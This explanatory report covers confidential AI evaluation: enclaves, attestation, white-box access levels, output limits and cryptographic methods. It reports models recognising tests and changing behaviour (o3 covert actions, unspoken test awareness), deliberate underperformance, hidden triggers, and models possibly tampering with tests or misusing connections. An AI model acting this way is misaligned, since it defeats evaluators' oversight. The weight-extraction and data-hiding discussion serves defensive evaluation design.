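| Operating system inside the enclave | Google |
| Service that checked the attestation report | Google |
| Model and serving program | Google |
| Processor enclave | Intel |
| GPU enclave | NVIDIA |
| Software for submission and approval | OpenMined |
| Prompts and judgement of the answers | MLCommons and AVERI |

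Intel and NVIDIA were independent of Google, and their chips encrypted or isolated the data regardless of what Google's administrators did. But if AVERI relies on Google's service to check the chips' reports, a dishonest Google could falsify the result. Google also had physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can compromise Intel TDX.

So the encryption was real, but the guarantee depended partly on Google's honesty, as NCC Group had also found with Private AI Compute. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. It would be fairer to say that Google's staff couldn't see the prompts by accident or in the normal course of their work, and that seeing them would otherwise have required a deliberate and probably risky attack.

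That is still better than sending prompts through the ordinary interface. Most contamination seems to be accidental, and a promise not to log prompts doesn't help if an engineer leaves a debugging tool on. In an enclave, the same mistake would produce encrypted data. AVERI can also reuse the prompts on the next model, which wouldn't be safe if Google had received them in readable form.

Two changes would make the claim much stronger. AVERI, or another organisation it asked, could verify the signatures from Intel and NVIDIA, and the partners could rent the enclave from a company other than Google. The 2024 trial had an independent operator, Microsoft, but no secrets to protect. For Google, using an outside operator would mean putting Gemini's weights in a competitor's data centre and worrying about that competitor's technicians.

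The claim that the pilot was the first of its kind is plausible, but it comes from the partners. Employees of Google, AVERI, Singapore's institute, OpenMined and MLCommons wrote the paper, and all five organizations took part in the pilot. MLCommons had earlier used the same Google service to test encrypted medical imaging models. Trask and colleagues next want to spread a test over many GPUs, because the largest models don't fit on one.

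### Letting users check which model passed

A successful test in an enclave doesn't show that the public gets the same model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer has a commercial reason to swap versions, since the model that behaves best in an audit may not be the one customers like most. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about it. A hash of the weights would be better than a name the developer assigns, because the developer can't transfer the hash to another model.

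Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a three-step protocol that uses such hashes:

1. An enclave receives the developer's encrypted model and rounds its weights to make it smaller. It signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. A developer whose model already fits can skip this step.
2. A fresh enclave receives the model, the auditor's code and the auditor's questions. It runs the code and publishes one overall result in a public log, in a signed statement that also contains the hashes of the model, code and questions.
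3. A third enclave serves the public. Before it accepts any prompts, it checks that the hash of the loaded model matches the one in the log, and it stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

A user can then confirm that the answer came from the audited model without seeing the weights or the audit questions. If the answer is harmful, she can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The auditor agrees on the code and questions with the regulator beforehand, so at least one other organisation can judge their quality.

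Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which don't support GPUs. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with weights rounded to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
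| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, weights at 16 bits | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary reports that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as a processor without one and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second compares the GPU with the processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 versus $0.12). At the measured speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

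The enclave's encryption accounted for very little of this. With the same number of cores, the protected system was only 10 percent slower. Nitro required a larger machine, which doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from working without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version with GPU enclaves would still cost about five times as much as normal, but Pour Demain's measurements suggest a much smaller difference.

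The rounding step is a more lasting problem. It lets a developer audit the rounded model and deploy the full-precision one, assuming the first is a valid approximation of the second. In the prototype's results, the full-precision model answered 58.9 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and the rounded one 51.4 percent, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this is the worse direction for an error, because the public would get a more capable model than the auditor saw.

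The third step also demands a lot from the developer. It would have to route all public traffic through enclaves and get a new audit after every update to the weights, because each update changes the hash. The hash covers the weights but not necessarily the instructions and filters that the developer adds, which can change the model's behaviour considerably. The developer could attest to those as well, but it would then have to commit to them publicly.

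Sun and Choi, in *ManaTEE*, describe a simpler open-source tool that began at TikTok in 2024. It hides the model but not the test, since both sides can read the evaluation script they agree on. The signed result includes hashes of the model and the script. This suits a company that wants to prove its score on a public benchmark, but not an evaluator who needs to keep the questions secret.

### What a good result would mean

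Suppose AVERI announced that Gemini had answered every prompt safely. If the hardware, the software and Google's part in the attestation were all sound, outsiders could conclude that a particular program had run a particular set of prompts, that Google hadn't seen them in advance and that nobody had altered the answers. The last two conclusions would remove two common reasons for distrusting a benchmark score.

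The evaluators couldn't conclude that Gemini was safe. MLCommons says that a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It adds that experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so they differ from what real users type, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. The number of prompts also matters. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of unsafe answers to similar prompts is below about 1 percent. If a service had a million such conversations a day, a 1 percent rate would mean unsafe answers in 10,000 of them.

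Keeping the questions secret makes bad ones harder to find. Researchers often discover errors in public benchmarks by reading them, but nobody outside AVERI and MLCommons can read these questions. An evaluator could reduce the problem by showing the questions to a regulator, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, or by publishing a random sample after the test and not using those questions again.

The pilot's paper doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's public service used. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that attestation lets auditors know they are "testing the correct weights". Attestation can show which weights the enclave loaded, if the software hashes them, but the auditor needs another source to find out which weights are correct. An auditor could run an easy partial check by sending the same few hundred unimportant prompts to the enclave and the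 public service and comparing the answers. A large difference would be suspicious, but a small one would not rule out a swap, because a developer could use a version that differs only on dangerous subjects.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are secret. A plain request for a nerve agent recipe may look like a test even if the model has never seen that prompt before. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by models among the threats to audits.

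### Would an enclave stop a model that tampers with its test?

Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave would halt if a very advanced model, for example one being tested for hacking skills, altered its own weights, its sandbox or the testing software. Their own warning about remote login counts against this. An administrator who logs in and changes the code of a running enclave doesn't change the hash it has already sent out, and neither would a model that changes the code from inside. Someone would have to measure the software again to detect the change.

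Measuring it again is difficult. In the pilot, the weights arrived after the enclave had started, so the startup measurements wouldn't cover them unless the loading software added its own measurement. Memory also changes during a test as the model writes answers and the test program records them, so a monitor would have to distinguish these changes from changes to parts that should stay fixed. The system would also need a way to respond to a mismatch. In the procedure above, people compare hashes before they send in their secrets, so the secrets are already inside by the time a model misbehaves.

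If the test gives a model a tool with an outside connection, the model can misuse that connection without changing any files, so every hash still matches. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a different mechanism, an inner sandbox that separates the model and the audit code from the rest of the enclave. A sandbox can also fail, but it is designed to restrict what a program can do.

An enclave may even make such a test harder to supervise. The operator's security team normally watches for break-ins with tools that read memory and logs, but an enclave hides its memory from the operator, so those tools can read only encrypted data. The two sides would have to build monitoring into the software they approve and agree in advance on which alarms it may send out.

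## Letting evaluators study a model's internals

In the Gemini pilot, evaluators saw only the model's written answers to their prompts. Written answers may not show whether a model behaved better because it recognised the test, or whether it has a dangerous ability that its safety training keeps it from using. To investigate, evaluators want to record and change the numbers inside a running model. Developers worry that those numbers would also help someone copy the model.

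### What written answers can't settle

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have that knowledge in its weights, and a thief could train the refusals away. The developer may also have tried to remove the knowledge and only partly succeeded. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lists suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and poorly removed knowledge among what black-box tests can't reliably detect.

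A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. If the phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, so a million random queries would cover one hundred-trillionth of them.

Some dangerous answers are also so rare that sampling is likely to miss them. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer from a single run. For example, if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, multiplying them gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model writes exactly that answer. The calculation covers only that wording, and a dangerous recipe can be worded in many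 ways.

### Recording, steering, gradients and fine-tuning

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. An evaluator can record these numbers, or activations, for prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, then use them to train a probe, a simple formula that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

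A model with only two activations might average (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on real ones. A probe that subtracts 2 from the first number gives test prompts an average score of 1 and real prompts an average of −1. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 0.4) scores 0.8, so the probe classifies it as a test.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. If the evaluator subtracts the difference between the two averages, (2, 0), from the new prompt's activations, she gets (0.8, 0.4), which look like the activations of a real prompt. The model continues from the altered activations, and she can see whether it now behaves worse.

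Gradients show which small changes to the input would make a chosen behaviour more likely, so an evaluator searching for a trigger can improve a phrase step by step, with less guesswork. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can bring out an ability that safety training has suppressed.

| Method | What it can help find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Signs that the model recognises a test or has knowledge it doesn't reveal | The probe may respond to the style of the prompts |
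| Steering | Whether behaviour changes when those signs are removed | A strong push can disrupt the model and cause odd behaviour of its own |
| Gradients | Hidden triggers and weak points in safeguards | The search can get stuck, so finding nothing proves little |
| Fine-tuning | Suppressed abilities | The training may teach the ability instead of uncovering it |

An evaluator can check for the last problem by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model learns just as quickly, the first result is only weak evidence of suppression.

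Evaluators can use these methods without fully understanding how the model works. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces the UK AI Security Institute's tool for recording and steering activations, defines such techniques as attempts to find or change information "without full understanding of how it is processed". The methods give evaluators more evidence than the model's answers alone, but they don't reveal its intentions.

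### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that models recognise tests and that this distorts every black-box result. Part of the evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on its o3 model, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these passages, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Both experiments required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

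A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed signs of test recognition 0.8 percent of the time. Using probes and a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found unspoken signs 6.5 percent of the time. When it suppressed the activations linked to test recognition in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

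The o3 result is the most persuasive of these because it measures a change in the model's behavior. The 6.5 percent figure depends on tools that interpret activations, and there are no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Still, an outside evaluator with only black-box access would have missed most of what Anthropic found and had to trust the company about the rest.

Apollo Research asks for the following:

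- the model's raw written reasoning
- permission to fine-tune the model
- versions with fewer safeguards
- activations, by default, wherever evaluators have reason to suspect that a model is recognising tests or underperforming on purpose
- the ability to steer the model, if the developer does so in its own tests

More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This seems the easiest demand to defend, since the developer has already built the tools and relies on their results. Apollo sells tests of models for deception, so it would benefit from the change.

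Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) goes further and argues that testing only the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It proposes that outsiders also examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If training has taught a model to hide a tendency, an earlier checkpoint may still show it. Evaluators would therefore need access to many versions of the model and much of the training record.

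### Why developers refuse

Developers fear that deeper access would help someone steal or reconstruct the model. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Those researchers had received the weights, which evaluators don't need. But Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients also makes reverse engineering easier and might allow someone to recover parts of a model or even its weights.

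Giving evaluators access to a model's internals raises concerns besides theft. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Her notes might describe ways around the safeguards, which criminals would want to know. Someone with permission to change the model could plant a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. The developer can protect customers from this by giving evaluators a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

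The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement internal ones. That wording leaves each company free to decide how deeply an evaluator may examine its model.

### Three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such decisions easier to compare. Each level includes everything in the one below. These levels are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels for audits.

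| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version trained without refusals, and the option to switch off safety filters | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
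| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, responses of safety filters | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, raw token scores, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, full access to safety filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or when test results decide whether to release the model |

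The paper matches the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is the paper's own interpretation of the Code. Even AL1 would have been an improvement for the evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They consider AL2 clearly within reach for developers today. But Apollo's central request is for activations, which belong to AL3. The paper is slightly inconsistent about this, because its general list of access methods counts observing activations as grey-box, but its definition of AL2 leaves them out. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include selected activations in AL2. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "AL2 access" should therefore also agree on a list of what it includes.

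Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders testing white-box access on a closed model, though Goodfire has since begun studying the internals of OpenAI's models.

### A glass box with a guarded exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an architecture that would let evaluators use a model's internals without receiving its weights. It has three parts:

- A secure enclave holds the weights and runs the model.
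- An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" offers a standard set of analyses and never returns the raw weights.
- An exit process controls which results leave, to limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct from them.

Pour Demain has a similar design. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it lets evaluators record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token.

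Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model recognises a test. With an interface of this kind, the work could go as follows:

1. She sends two sets of encrypted prompts, one that resembles tests and one that resembles real use.
2. She asks the interface to record activations from a layer about halfway through the model. They stay inside the enclave.
3. The interface trains a probe on them, checks it on prompts it held back and reports its accuracy.
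4. She runs the probe on 10,000 new conversations.
5. The exit checks the form and size of the results, deducts them from her allowance and releases them.

A fixed set of analyses makes review much easier than in double-blind evaluation, where each side has to approve the other's code for every test. The developer can examine each analysis once and then let many evaluators use it. But an evaluator who thinks of a new analysis has to wait until someone adds it. A fixed set therefore falls short of de facto white-box access, which, as *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* defined it, allows any analysis.

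The ICML paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production. The interface is a design that still has to be built and tested, and the paper proposes a small pilot facility to do this. Its view of enclaves seems right for protection against a cloud company's ordinary staff, but too optimistic about someone who can attach a device to the memory bus. Trask and colleagues also leave hiding the model's architecture to future work. Hiding it is harder when evaluators study internals, because the number of activations reveals the width of a layer. In the example above, the evaluator asks for a layer "about halfway through" so that she doesn't have to know how many layers there are.

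The paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another. In any layout, it matters who owns the machines, because the owner could tamper with the hardware. The two sides also have to decide who controls the exit, because that party may see the results before the evaluator does.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can help provide that access. It also notes that practice lags behind what is possible.

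### What the results could reveal

The exit matters because one wide enough for a model's activations could also let out its weights. A model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, produces 655,360 activations per token. At 2 bytes each, that is about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens. A typical model of this shape has around 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB, or about a ninth of that.

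Probe scores are tiny by comparison. If the evaluator takes home one four-byte score for each of 10,000 conversations, she has 40 KB.

Raw activations pose a problem beyond their volume because they contain information about the weights. Much of a model consists of linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Anyone with enough matched inputs and outputs can work out the matrix. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might turn (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, 2) into (4, 6). Raising the second input by 1 adds (1, 3) to the output, so those are the second input's weights. Subtracting them from (3, 3) gives the first input's weights, (2, 0).

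For a linear layer with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 suitable input-output pairs are enough to work out the weights. Recordings of the residual stream don't give such clean pairs, because other calculations come between the linear layers. But the example shows why a developer can't treat activations as harmless just because they aren't weights. Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. For a single linear formula, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights.

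Limiting the volume of results an evaluator can take away helps protect the weights. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million weights and takes up 134 MB, so 40 KB of results can hold only about 0.03 percent of it. The architecture can be described in a few lines, so the limit does little to protect it. Full lists of token scores can also reveal details of the architecture. If a model's last layer turns 8,192 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens, an evaluator can work out the 8,192 from a pattern in the scores.

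Probe scores are safe only if the evaluator can't choose too many probes. Each score gives her an equation whose unknowns are a token's activations at one layer. With 8,192 different probes on the same token, she could solve for all of those activations. So 10,000 scores might cover 10,000 conversations, or they might reveal all of one token's activations at that layer. The exit therefore has to track which scores she requests as well as how many.

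### Five ways to limit a release

The table shows how five limits would affect those 10,000 scores.

| Limit | What leaves | What it prevents | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Counts of scores in ten ranges, under 20 bytes | Nearly all leakage through the scores | She can't see which conversations scored high |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 5 KB | Hiding data in the last digits | Small differences |
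| Random noise | 40 KB | Exact reconstruction | She needs more conversations for the same certainty |
| Quotas | 40 KB, deducted from an allowance | Slow theft over many requests | She may run out before she can follow up a finding |
| Human review | 40 KB, after a delay | Obvious misuse | Speed, and privacy from the reviewer |

Adding random noise to scores hides individual scores better than it hides their average. If each score has noise of about 0.1, the noise in an average of 10,000 scores is only about 0.001. But an evaluator who can repeat a question 100 times and average the answers cuts the noise in that score to about 0.01. The system should therefore return the same noisy answer whenever a question is repeated. Differential privacy gives a formal way to set the amount of noise, but it is usually used to hide one person's record, not a model's weights.

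Rounding has a similar weakness, because someone with many rounded results can still reconstruct an approximate copy of the model. That copy may be good enough for a thief, since models work fairly well with their weights rounded to 4 bits.

Quotas should cover all evaluators together, because an intruder who controls several accounts can combine their allowances.

Human reviewers are good at noticing requests that make no sense, but they can't recognise data hidden in numbers. A dishonest evaluator could use half the bits in each four-byte score to carry other data, hiding 20 KB in a table that looks normal. Rounding the scores to 16 levels removes most of that space. The limits therefore work best together, with automatic rounding and quotas for routine results and human review for unusual ones.

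### The June 2026 test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on Tinfoil's enclave service to find out whether existing tools for studying a model's internals would work in an enclave. It used vllm-lens, the AI Security Institute's tool. The account by McCann-Sayles and Verma comes from Tinfoil, which benefits from a favourable result. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so there was no real secret to protect in the test.

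The table breaks down the slowdowns. The last column gives the figures for GLM-5.1, but the times seem to come from a different model, which Tinfoil doesn't name.

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from enclave | Same for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running, with recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recorded instructions switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
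| vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The middle row explains most of the difference. An enclave slows exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Serving software normally limits these exchanges by saving a sequence of instructions and replaying it on the GPU. But vllm-lens attaches Python code, called a hook, to the layers it records, and the replay doesn't run that code. The tool therefore turns replay off, and the processor goes back to sending hundreds of separate instructions for each token.

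Protection added 0.049 seconds with the recordings on and almost 11 times as much, 0.525 seconds, with them off. The hooks themselves added a few percentage points at most. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for every layer that the evaluator isn't studying, but nobody has reported building this.

The headline figure compares vllm-lens in an enclave with vllm-lens outside one, so it leaves out the larger slowdown. Switching off the recordings made the model about 3.6 times slower even outside the enclave. From ordinary unprotected running to vllm-lens in an enclave, the time rose almost fivefold, from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds.

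*vLLM-Lens* reports a much smaller slowdown, about 20 percent compared with ordinary software, for 1,000 answers from a model with 30 billion parameters and with activations recorded at one layer. The slowdown was probably smaller because this test processed many requests at once, so the delays mattered less. The paper also reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with GLM-5, the previous version, in under six minutes on five servers without enclaves. Adding 33 percent would bring that to under eight minutes, and the extra time would be a weak reason to refuse an evaluation.

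The test leaves other parts of the design unproven. Vllm-lens works only with the residual stream, so these figures don't cover gradients or the analysis of mixture-of-experts models. The tool also returns activations to whoever requests them, so the design needs a controlled exit between the tool and the evaluator. Tinfoil says that Pour Demain also demonstrated such controls, but it doesn't give their limits or report any attempt to get around them. It also doesn't report what the recordings revealed about GLM-5.1.

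### What a tight exit can hide

Limits on results may hide what the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger, and a probe scores the ten conversations that contain it at 1 and the other 9,990 at 0.02. The average score is 0.021, compared with 0.020 without the trigger. If the exit releases only an average rounded to two decimal places, the evaluator sees 0.02 either way and may conclude that the model has no trigger.

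A count of the conversations in each of ten ranges would fit in less than 20 bytes and show that ten conversations are at the top of the scale. The choice of summary matters far more here than the amount of data. The evaluator could then ask for those ten conversations in full, and a reviewer could check them in a few minutes.

She can do this only if she knows in advance what to look for. Research on internals often begins when someone looks through a lot of data and notices something odd, which is difficult when the exit releases only 40 KB. A developer could let her explore the activations on a screen at its site and apply the limits only to what she takes away. She would then learn more about the architecture, and the developer would have to rely on contracts to keep her from using that knowledge elsewhere.

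A developer that can veto each release can also block an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk. The two sides can make this harder by agreeing on the limits before the test, having software apply them, and letting the evaluator publish how often and why the developer refused a release. The risk of weight theft is a good reason to withhold raw activations but a poor one to withhold 10,000 rounded scores from a single probe.

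## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted chip

An enclave protects data only while the chip maker's keys stay secret and nobody tampers with the machine. Cryptographers have developed methods that depend on neither condition. Multi-party computation lets two or more parties calculate together on numbers that none of them can read. Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate on another's encrypted numbers. A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the secret inputs, that someone did a calculation correctly. Each party still has to trust its own computers and the people who wrote its software, and all of these methods need far more computation than an enclave.

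### Multi-party computation

Suppose a developer has the secret number 7 and an evaluator has 12, and they want to know 2 × 7 + 3 × 12. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every result. The developer picks a random number, 81, sends it to the evaluator and keeps 26, because 81 + 26 = 107, which ends in 07. The evaluator splits 12 in the same way, sending 57 and keeping 55. Each of these four numbers is called a share. A single share is a random number, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

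| | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's number | 26 | 81 | 07 |
| Evaluator's number | 57 | 55 | 12 |
| 2 × first + 3 × second | 23 | 27 | 50 |

Each party calculates the last row from its own column, and the two results add up to 50. Once the developer sees the 50, it can work out that the evaluator's number was 12. In a longer calculation, the parties therefore keep intermediate results split into shares and combine only the shares of the final results.

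The multipliers 2 and 3 were public. In a test of a secret model, the weights and the inputs are both secret, so the parties have to multiply two shared numbers, and neither can do its part alone. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, starts with two random numbers, u and v, and their product, z. The parties hold these only in shares, so neither knows them. To multiply w by x, they reveal the differences d = w − u and e = x − v, and then use the identity

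wx = z + dv + eu + de

With w = 7, x = 12, u = 4, v = 5 and z = 20, the parties reveal the differences 3 and 7, and their shares of the answer add up to 20 + 15 + 28 + 21 = 84. No one can learn anything about w or x from these differences, provided the parties never reuse u and v.

Multiplying two secrets therefore takes an exchange of messages. The parties can exchange all the messages for one layer of a model at once, but they have to finish that exchange before starting the next layer. Comparisons, such as checking whether a number is above zero, are slower because the parties may have to work through the number bit by bit. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives figures for a small model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. If the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret, one prediction needs about 435,000 comparisons. Done bit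 by bit, these take 1,727 rounds of messages, and each server sends 481 MB. A newer technique called function secret sharing reduces this to 90 rounds and 41.5 MB. If each round took 4 milliseconds, the servers would spend about 7 seconds waiting with the old technique and 0.4 seconds with the new one.

Language models are much larger and contain functions that are poorly suited to this method. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes two of them, softmax and GELU, as notoriously demanding to compute with either multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption. *FESC* (2026) cites an earlier system, PUMA, which took five minutes to produce a single token with LLaMA-7B. *FuseFSS* (2026) applies function secret sharing to language models on two servers with one GPU each, but the servers also need gigabytes of new keys for every inference.

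If the developer and the evaluator run the two servers themselves, neither sees the other's secret and they don't need to trust anyone else. But the evaluator then needs powerful machines and a fast connection to the developer. The developer and evaluator could instead hire two outside companies to run the servers, but those companies could recover everything by pooling their shares. FuseFSS also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and it doesn't hide the structure of the calculation, so a developer who considers its model's architecture secret would need more protection.

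Multi-party computation can answer the same question as double-blind evaluation, but it doesn't show that the developer supplied the weights its customers use.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts her question, the developer's server runs the model on the encrypted question, and only she can decrypt the answer. The server does nearly all the computation, and the two sides exchange few messages.

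A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows how this is possible. The evaluator's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit m, she picks random numbers r and q and calculates

c = m + 10r + 1,001q

A user whose secret key is 1,001 encrypts a digit m as m + 10r + 1,001q, where r and q are whole numbers she chooses. The term 10r is noise, which makes the key hard to find. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder. For example, she encrypts the inputs 2 and 1 as 8,030 (with r = 2 and q = 8) and 5,016 (with r = 1 and q = 5). The server has a model with weights 3 and 2, so it calculates 3 × 8,030 + 2 × 5,016 = 34,122 without knowing the inputs. She divides this by 1,001, gets a remainder of 88 and reads the answer, 8, which is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1.

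The remainders started at 22 and 11 and grew to 88. Multiplying encrypted numbers makes the remainders grow much faster. The product of the two inputs has a remainder of 22 × 11 = 242, and its last digit, 2, is still correct. If the server multiplies by the first input again, the result is 242 × 22 = 5,324. This is larger than the key, so the evaluator gets a remainder of 319 and reads 9 instead of the correct answer, 4.

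Real schemes use far larger numbers but have the same problem. Before a result becomes unreadable, the server can refresh it with a procedure called bootstrapping. In effect, the server runs the decryption steps on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new encryption of the same number. Bootstrapping is slow, and in CKKS, the scheme that most language-model systems use, it also makes the numbers slightly less accurate.

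Non-linear functions use up multiplications quickly. The server can only add and multiply, but a language model also needs exponentials, division and square roots, so engineers approximate these with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ. At x = 1 it gives 2.5, close to the true value of 2.72, but at x = 4 it gives 13 instead of 54.6. A polynomial that must be accurate over a wider range needs more terms, and so more multiplications and bootstrapping. Fan, Chen and colleagues explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) that a few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest, which widens the range the polynomials must cover for all of them.

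The Themis system ran a 128-token input through Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU. An older design took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. One such pass is enough to choose only the first token of an answer. If Themis took as long for every later token, a 200-token answer would take about 20 hours. The method in *Cachemir* (2026) is designed to avoid this by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, as ordinary serving software does with unencrypted ones.

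Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. That remains true for commercial services and the largest models. *TurboFHE* (2026), which spreads the work over many GPUs, still describes the method as needing a lot of computation and memory. But the judgement is starting to look too pessimistic for small tests. An evaluator with 500 multiple-choice questions of at most 128 tokens each, needing only one token per answer, could use Themis to test an 8-billion-parameter model without showing anyone the questions. This would take about 51 hours on one H100, or about five hours on ten.

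The developer would learn only the number and length of the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would receive the model's outputs but not its weights. However, Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't claim to protect them, so a developer would have to check what the encrypted results might reveal about them. The researchers also assume that the server follows the protocol, so a dishonest developer could substitute a less harmful model without the evaluator being able to tell.

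### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof addresses that last problem. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove that a particular output came from those weights.

Suppose a model again has weights 3 and 2, and everyone keeps only remainders after division by 23. To commit to a weight w, the developer picks a random number r and publishes 2ʷ × 3ʳ. It picks r = 4 for the first weight and r = 7 for the second, so the commitments are 4 and 8. The evaluator sends the inputs 2 and 1. The developer replies that the output is 8 and also reveals 2 × 4 + 1 × 7 = 15, the sum of its random numbers weighted by the same inputs.

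The evaluator can check this from the commitments alone. She raises each commitment to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results, which gives 4² × 8 = 128 and leaves a remainder of 13. Then she calculates 2⁸ × 3¹⁵, which also leaves 13. If the developer had claimed an output of 9, the second calculation would have left 3. She learns that twice the first weight plus the second equals 8, which she already knew from the output.

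With numbers this small, a cheat could search for a false answer that passes, so real schemes use much larger numbers. These schemes also have to prove that every layer of the model was computed correctly without revealing the results passed between layers, and this takes most of the computation.

**The proof does not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer.** The developer's machines run the model on readable prompts before producing the proof, so the developer can keep the prompts and train on them. A proof can show whether a stated output came from a particular model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* applies the idea to whole benchmarks, so that a developer can prove a private model's score on public inputs. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, let developers commit to training data as well and prove answers to audit questions, but its demonstrations covered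 image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

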